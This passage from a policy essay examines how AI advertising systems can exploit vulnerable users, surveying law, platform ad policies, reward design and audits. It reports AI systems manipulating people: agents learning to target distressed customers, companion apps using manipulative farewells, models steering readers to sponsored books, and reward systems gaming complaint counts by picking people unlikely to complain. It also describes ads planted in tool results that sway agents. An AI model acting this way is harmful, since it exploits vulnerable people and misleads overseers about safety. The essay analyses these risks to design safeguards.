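An FTC lawyer would not need to prove purpose, knowledge or a listed disability. A debt equivalent to €8,000 is a substantial injury. People in a manic episode can't reasonably avoid an offer timed for the hours when their judgement is worst, and it is hard to see what benefit requires sending it at 2 a.m. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC gave the example of sellers who exert undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as by promoting fraudulent cures to cancer patients. The lender would reply that its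 product was genuine and that most recipients could ignore the offer.

Lenders must also follow a federal ban on "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's inability to protect their own interests when choosing a financial product. This ban fits the loan case more closely than any other law discussed here. But its main enforcer, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, cut back its work sharply in 2025.

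In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how they make money from users' engagement, how they use what people tell the chatbots, and how they test for harm, especially to children and teenagers. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry, and they are not a finding that the companies broke the law.

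Utah has the most specific advertising rule. Its 2025 law on mental-health chatbots covers chatbots that use generative AI and that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition. These chatbots may advertise a product only if they clearly label the advertisement and disclose any business relationship behind it. The supplier also may not use what a person writes to the chatbot to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. The state can fine companies up to $2,500 for each violation.

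The second rule is more valuable, given how little labels changed readers' choices in the book experiment. It makes the whole conversation off limits, which blocks the detection step without anyone having to define distress or prove harm. It would protect the woman if she had written her messages to a therapy app that sold advertising. It doesn't apply to a lender's assistant. However much people tell a general chatbot about their sleep, the rule covers it only if they would reasonably take it for a source of therapy.

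California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, focuses on safety. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Users they know to be minors get extra protection, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't restrict advertising, and it exempts chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, so it would not cover a lender's assistant.

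A Washington State bill from January 2026, HB 2225, dealt more directly with selling through attachment. It would forbid companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques to prolong minors' engagement, such as asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them. This provision comes closer to addressing the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded than anything in California's law, but it would not protect lonely adults.

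### China's approach

China's internet regulator takes almost the opposite view of detection. In December 2025 it published draft rules for "human-like" interactive AI services, which imitate a person's character and way of communicating and engage users emotionally. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and step in when someone shows extreme emotions or signs of addiction. If a user talked explicitly about suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. After two hours of continuous use, the service would have to remind the user to pause.

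The draft also forbids providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Leading someone to take an expensive loan during mania seems a natural example. However, the rules would apply only if the chatbot offering the loan imitated a person and interacted emotionally, so they might not cover a lender's form with a chat window.

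A provider that has to monitor distress can't easily claim it didn't know a user was unwell. But monitoring also gives the provider a continuously updated record of who is distressed, which would be useful to a marketing agent. The draft limits what providers can do with conversation data, but users would have to trust both the company and the state to respect those limits. European lawmakers have so far declined to require monitoring, accepting the risk that providers could claim ignorance.

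### Enforcement so far

Regulators have already punished companies for using sensitive data in advertising, mostly in cases where people, rather than software, decided to share or use the data. In 2023 the FTC settled with BetterHelp, an online therapy company, for $7.8 million. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp had given Facebook the email addresses of people who had been in therapy so that Facebook could show BetterHelp's advertisements to similar people, and that this brought in tens of thousands of paying users. Facebook's software was in a sense detecting people who resembled therapy patients, although the advertisements were for counselling.

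In Europe, Norway's data-protection authority fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner (about €6.5 million) in 2021 for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. It decided that the mere fact that someone uses an app for gay and bisexual people is special category data, which supports the broad view that data counts as sensitive if sensitive traits can be inferred from it. In 2024, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target EU users by the groups they had joined, after the Commission asked whether this broke the DSA's ban on using sensitive data to target ads. Membership of a group for people with a particular illness, for example, would reveal a good deal about a person's health. Italy's data-protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because it had no proper legal basis for using people's data.

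In the United States, state governments have begun to sue chatbot companies. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, reports that Kentucky's attorney general accused Character.AI of subjecting residents to an uncontrolled experiment, and that California's attorney general made a similar allegation against OpenAI in a lawsuit on 16 November 2026. As Phillips describes them, these allegations concern safety rather than advertising.

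Character.AI also filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October 2026. Phillips worries that its vast collection of intimate conversations, some with very young users, could now be sold or licensed. A buyer with a marketing agent would then have messages in which people described their worst moments, and Character.AI would no longer control how those messages were used.

None of these cases involved a system that had learned on its own to exploit a mental state. Investigators usually start from visible evidence, such as a file that one company sent to another or a targeting option in an advertiser's menu, but the loan case would leave neither. To find the pattern, a regulator would need records of which customers got which offers and how they responded, and it would have to know to ask for them. The AI Act requires detailed record-keeping for "high-risk" systems, which include software that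 assesses whether someone is creditworthy. An agent that only chooses whom to send an offer, and at what hour, doesn't clearly belong in that category.

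## Changes to the design of advertising systems

The lender in the loan case could stop its 2 a.m. offers without waiting for a court to decide what counts as health data. It could keep the agent away from customers who seem unwell, reward it for something other than accepted loans, hide message times from it, or let customers block offers. Each change addresses a different step that could lead to harm, so a company can adopt one in good faith and still cause harm in another way.

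| Safeguard | Step it mainly acts on |
|---|---|
| No advertisements in sensitive conversations | Learning to use a vulnerability |
| No advertising at all | Learning to use a vulnerability |
| Penalties for harm in the system's objective | Learning to use a vulnerability |
| Limits on the data a system can use | Detection |
| Limits on frequency, and opt-outs from types of advertising | Change in behaviour |
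| Spending delays and caps | Change in behaviour, and damage to mental health |
| Audits of vulnerable groups | None directly, but they can find failures at every step |

### Keeping advertisements out of sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, keep advertisements out of conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, significant mental-health distress, or a sensitive health condition in the user, a relative or a close friend. They also exclude conversations involving a real person's emotional vulnerability or serious instability, such as grief, loneliness, unstable housing or serious financial hardship.

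Other rules limit what businesses can advertise. OpenAI doesn't accept advertisements for gambling, alcohol or diet pills, or for health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions".

OpenAI has expanded the range of advertising it permits since the launch in February, when it promised to keep advertisements away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it stopped automatically blocking advertisements in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. In July it set out which health and financial businesses could apply for approval. Approved American advertisers can now promote personal loans, credit cards, dietary supplements and minor cosmetic procedures, among other things. OpenAI added legal services in August.

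This is less of a retreat than it may seem. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* distinguishes rules on who can advertise from those on where advertisements can appear, and the ban on advertising in conversations about mental distress remains. Someone who asks how a mortgage works is not usually in crisis. The policy's wording is also clearer. Snyder, in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, written for an advertising-industry body, complained about its loosely defined terms, such as "sensitive user journeys". The November version drops that phrase and gives concrete examples.

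The rules deal well with the obvious cases. Participants in a workshop described in *Queering the Audits* (2026) imagined a chatbot user who mentions a gambling problem and then sees casino promotions. OpenAI's policy would block those promotions on two grounds, because it excludes gambling advertisements and also keeps advertisements out of conversations about gambling.

The policy works less well for people who don't describe themselves as unwell. Casinos may still advertise hotel stays if gambling isn't the focus, so the Las Vegas trip in Tufekci's example could still be advertised. The woman in the loan case feels wonderful, so she might tell ChatGPT about her exciting business idea without mentioning hardship or distress. Her conversation would look commercial, and advertisements for personal loans are permitted. The placement rules also apply to each conversation separately, so someone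 who describes a breakdown in one chat can see advertisements in the next.

### Detecting vulnerability in order to protect people

This kind of filter creates a paradox, because a system must detect vulnerability to avoid exploiting it. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how a language model could recognise sensitive topics among the billions of personal questions people submit. Gross and van Kolfschooten report that around 10% of ChatGPT users turn to it for emotional support. A filter as accurate as the detector in the earlier example would fail to protect 15 of 50 distressed people.

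OpenAI already withholds advertisements from accounts that it predicts belong to children, and it says that typical times of use are one of the signals behind that prediction. Late-night use is also a weak sign of depression, so the same data can be used to protect users or to sell to them, depending on which part of the system receives the prediction.

A company can reduce the danger by using the detector only to block advertisements. The advertising system would receive a yes or no for each conversation, without a reason, and the company would delete the answer afterwards. The company could also afford to be cautious, since wrongly withholding one advertisement cost OpenAI 6 cents at the launch price of $60 per thousand views. However, a filter that wrongly blocked a fifth of all eligible conversations would lose roughly a fifth of the advertising revenue.

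The filter also determines what the advertising system learns from. If it removes every conversation in which people name their distress, the system gets no clicks or sales from those conversations and can't learn what works in them. But the system still learns from the conversations the filter misses, mostly those with distressed people who never said that anything was wrong.

OpenAI's policy describes automated review with human oversight but gives no error rate, and outside figures don't provide one either. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found advertisements on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts tested in July. Search Engine Journal points out that these were commercial queries, so they can't show whether advertisements appeared in the personal conversations that the rules protect. SE Ranking, which sells a tool for tracking such advertisements, also found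 that more than half of those on relationship prompts were off-topic, which looks more like crude matching than exploitation.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) offers a method that researchers could adapt to test the filter. A language model played 30 kinds of vulnerable user, with different problems and aims, and talked to nine chatbots for up to ten turns. The study assessed the chatbots' replies, but researchers could hold the same conversations through free ChatGPT accounts and count the advertisements. If they held three conversations for each kind of user and saw no advertisements in any of the 90, the filter's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, so a convincing test would need thousands of conversations.

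### No advertising at all

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has promised not to carry advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) summarises the commitment as ruling out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on Claude's answers, and product placements that users didn't ask for. The company therefore doesn't have to work out which conversations are too sensitive for an advertisement.

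The argument for such a promise is about incentives. Advertising brings in what dfewer's *Advertising Will Change AI* calls "a second customer", and the developer may start to shape its users to suit that customer. But Anthropic's promise is voluntary and covers Claude's own conversations. Other businesses can build assistants on the same model and give them sales targets. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the five models that steered readers towards sponsored books when researchers told them to. A company without advertisers may also want to keep people talking or subscribing. Companion apps produced manipulative farewells even though they weren't selling other companies' products.

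OpenAI argues that advertising pays for free access. People who can't afford a subscription benefit from a better free chatbot, and some use it for support they couldn't otherwise get. So far the contribution is modest. At the end of August, advertising was bringing in about $1 billion a year, or roughly a dollar for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, though many of them had a paid plan or lived in countries without advertisements.

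The economics of ChatGPT advertising may also increase the pressure to sell. In *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, Rijo (2026) calculates that at Google's rate of return, a click on a ChatGPT advertisement would be worth about $0.26 to the advertiser. The only account whose price was known paid $1.72 per click. One account is weak evidence, but if the gap is typical, OpenAI will have to charge less or make its advertisements sell more.

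If only paying users can avoid advertisements, the people who see them will on average have less money, and will probably include more people with mental illness, whose incomes tend to be lower. OpenAI partly avoids this by letting free users turn off advertisements in exchange for fewer messages and no access to some tools, such as image generation. A free chatbot without advertising is therefore possible, though it is more limited.

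### Changing the objective

A company that keeps advertising can change what its system optimises. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's Asad Awan said that the company puts user trust ahead of advertisers' interests and revenue. That priority can affect an optimising system only if it is expressed as a number. In March, OpenAI reported no impact on its measures of consumer trust and said that people rarely dismissed advertisements. Both results are reassuring about most users, but someone in a manic episode may not want to dismiss an advertisement that will lead her to spend €8,000.

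A more direct method is to subtract expected harm from the reward. For a person with data x, the system would give each message m this score:

score(m, x) = v × p(m, x) − λ × h(m, x)

Here v is the profit on a sale, p is the chance of a sale, h is the chance that the message causes harm, and λ is the penalty for each harm. The system will send an urgent message, u, instead of a neutral one, n, only if

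v × [p(u, x) − p(n, x)] > λ × [h(u, x) − h(n, x)]

In the earlier example of the online shop, each sale earned $20, and compulsive buyers bought 10% of the time after the urgent message and 2% after the neutral one. The left side is therefore $1.60 per person. If the urgent message seriously harms 5% of these buyers and the neutral message harms 1%, the difference is 4 percentage points, so the system stops sending the urgent message once the penalty exceeds $40 per harm.

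That threshold depends on how well the shop measures harm. If it detects only one case in four, the penalty has to exceed $160. If it knows only the average harm for its whole audience, 3% of whom are compulsive buyers, the measured difference shrinks to 0.12 percentage points and the penalty has to exceed about $1,333. A shop could therefore include a penalty of $100 in good faith and see no change in the system's behaviour.

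Refunds and complaints are the easiest signs of harm to count, because companies already record them. However, a system that loses reward for each complaint can improve its score either by not pressuring people who are likely to be harmed or by targeting people who are unlikely to complain. People who are ashamed of their spending, or too depressed to fill in a form, are unlikely to complain. A company can also reduce refunds by making them harder to get, which would make the system look safer while leaving customers worse off.

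Human judgements of the messages could supplement these records. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared different ways of inserting an advertisement into 258 chatbot conversations and chose the version that felt more trustworthy and less manipulative. A company could train a model to predict such choices and use it in the penalty. This might catch pushy language, but the judges would probably see nothing wrong with a polite and truthful loan offer that is manipulative because of its timing. In the training experiments with simulated jurors, penalties greatly reduced misaligned tactics but also made the models less persuasive, so a company that adopts them would probably lose some sales.

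A company can limit how often it sends marketing messages without judging anyone's state of mind. Sky Betting and Gaming selected RTM for 114 email campaigns in one month, and a limit of one a week would have removed more than 95% of them. Such a limit works only if it covers all of a company's channels, and it doesn't restrain the other companies a gambler uses. A system limited to one message a week will also send it when the customer is most likely to buy, which could be when they are most vulnerable. A company can prevent this by fixing the time of messages as well as their number.

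### Limiting what the system knows

Limits on data apply earlier, at the detection step. An advertising system can draw on the current question, the whole session, or everything the person has said before. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Microsoft uses the whole session to trigger advertisements in its Copilot chatbot. With personalisation on, ChatGPT also uses past chats. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a more cautious rollout, in which OpenAI starts with the current question, rough location and device, and asks users before it personalises advertisements.

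Snyder considers a lasting profile more troubling than an advertisement matched to the current topic. He recommends using the least specific signal that works and never turning sensitive conversations into lasting advertising categories. Google set a precedent in 2017 when it decided to stop using the content of Gmail messages to personalise advertisements.

Under this approach, a chatbot could show a mattress advertisement to someone who asks about mattresses but couldn't use the fact that she has mentioned insomnia every night for a month. The loss to advertisers is uncertain. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal data made messages only slightly more persuasive, but they didn't measure the value of choosing the right audience, which is what platforms use most of their data for.

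Some companies exclude sensitive subjects instead of old conversations. Meta uses what people tell its AI tools to target advertisements on its social networks, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea. It has said that it will leave out conversations about health, political views and sexual orientation. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how Meta will apply this exclusion. Meta faces the same difficulty as OpenAI does with its filter, because it must identify these conversations before it can ignore them.

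A ban on targeting by inferred mood would be even harder to check. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes how auditors tested whether platforms obeyed the EU's ban on targeting with sensitive data. YouTube's auditors relied on the fact that advertisers can't select sensitive categories, and TikTok's tested whether the platform blocked forbidden keywords. These checks would catch an advertiser who asked to target depressed users, but they wouldn't reveal a delivery model that had learned to favour people who type quickly at 3 a.m.

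A short list of permitted inputs, such as the current topic, language and country, is easier to verify because an auditor can see what enters the system without guessing what it infers. The current topic may still reveal a lot, though, and advertisers can bring in information from elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) describes tests by the news site 404 Media, which found that advertisers can upload lists of people they want to reach in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it requires at least 25,000 matched users and that being on a list doesn't by itself cause an advertisement to appear. A large lender could still upload a list of customers who had accepted its offers at night, without ChatGPT having to infer anything about them.

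The same tool can protect people, because advertisers can use shorter lists to exclude users. The lender could upload a list of the customers who had asked it to stop. It would have to trust OpenAI to use that list only to withhold advertisements, since a list of people who struggle with borrowing would be valuable to other lenders.

### Giving users control

ChatGPT users can hide an advertisement, delete their advertising data or turn personalisation off. These controls affect advertising in general, but a person recovering from an addiction or an eating disorder may need to avoid only a few kinds of product. Google already lets people limit advertisements about gambling, alcohol and weight loss. A setting like this might help people like those Gak and colleagues interviewed about weight-loss advertisements. The system would not have to detect who is vulnerable, because users would decide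 for themselves which advertisements to limit.

The main weakness of letting users switch off categories of advertisements is that advertisements can be misclassified. For example, a company can sell a diet as a "wellness plan". Users' choices can also reveal private information, since somebody who switches off gambling advertisements may well have a gambling problem. The platform must not let any other part of its system use that information.

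Controls for people whose conditions come and go should be quick to turn on and slow to turn off. Several British banks let customers block gambling payments, and some make them wait at least 48 hours before the block comes off. By contrast, when ChatGPT users who have chosen to go without advertisements reach their message limit, a banner may offer to bring the advertisements back immediately. This is convenient for most users, but the offer comes when they are most likely to want to reverse their choice.

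Spending delays apply the same principle at the checkout. A rule that any loan or purchase above $200 must wait until the next afternoon would protect someone who is tired, lonely or drunk. It would do less for someone with mania, because the purchase may seem just as brilliant the next day. They would be better protected by a monthly spending cap that they set while well, or by having a trusted relative approve large payments. Either would also limit the debt if every earlier safeguard failed. These restrictions could block urgent purchases, such as replacing a broken boiler on a Sunday night, so there has to be a way to make exceptions.

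A software agent that shops on the user's behalf could apply such rules automatically. It could ignore countdown clocks, compare prices and refuse to buy anything between midnight and 8 a.m. Advertisers would also be unable to exploit moods such as loneliness, which the agent doesn't have.

Advertisers could try to influence a customer's AI agent instead of the customer. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test in which 12 AI models recommended treatments for 33 cases written by doctors. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. *Ads for Agents* (2026) found that some servers already place advertisements in the results they return to agents through the Model Context Protocol. The user may never see these advertisements. An agent would also be little help if it obeyed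 every instruction, since a customer in a manic episode could tell it to buy plane tickets. It would have to give more weight to the limits she set while well, and many people would find that hard to accept from software.

### Auditing vulnerable groups separately

An audit can show whether the other safeguards work, although it can't stop a harmful message. Outside researchers have begun to audit advertising on ChatGPT. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees advertisements on its free and low-cost plans. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and ethnic groups, and collected 3,602 advertisements from more than 127,000 conversations.

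Accounts representing lower-income neighbourhoods saw more advertisements. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 in median household income, so an account representing a neighbourhood on $50,000 would have about 1.5 times the odds of one on $70,000. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from advertisers' targeting, differences between the conversations or something else. Income is only loosely related to vulnerability, but the result shows that outsiders can find differences in the advertising a chatbot shows to different groups.

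Simulated accounts require careful controls. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok, created each account twice, with the same name, age and behaviour, to measure how much the advertisements varied by chance. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), another TikTok audit, covered four topics in one location over ten days. It warns that new accounts may not show how the system treats people with a long history. This limitation matters for studying manipulation, because a system may need months of data to learn when someone is vulnerable.

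A company can test its own models more precisely. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) kept the advertisement fixed and changed only a phrase about the user. GPT-4o rated an engineering job as a good or fair match for a man in all ten trials, but for a woman in only three. The same test could replace "I slept well" with "I haven't slept for three days" and compare the scores for a loan advertisement. A much higher score with the second phrase would show the company, before any customer sees the result, that its system treats signs of distress as a reason to sell.

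Simulated users can't get into debt or become depressed, so measuring harm requires records of real people. A useful log would include each message, its time and price, the alternatives the system considered and their scores, and what the customer did next. The lender could then see that its agent tended to message some customers at 2 a.m., and how many of their loans went unpaid.

Auditors could check whether a system exploits vulnerable customers without the company having to diagnose anyone while they use the service. They could wait a year, identify customers who had since banned themselves from gambling or sought help with debt, and compare what the system had sent them with what it had sent others who spent similar amounts at the start. If the first group had received more offers late at night or just after heavy losses, the system had probably learned to use their vulnerability, even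 if nobody could see that vulnerability at the time. The audit would miss people who never sought help.

Such logs would be among the most sensitive records a company holds, and a buyer could acquire them if the company went bankrupt. Keeping them would also conflict with users' existing ability to delete their data. When people delete their advertising data in ChatGPT, OpenAI removes it from its servers within 30 days, which protects their privacy but may destroy evidence of what the system showed them. An independent body could hold coded copies for a fixed period, store the names separately, and let people who delete their records from the platform choose whether to keep them in the audit.
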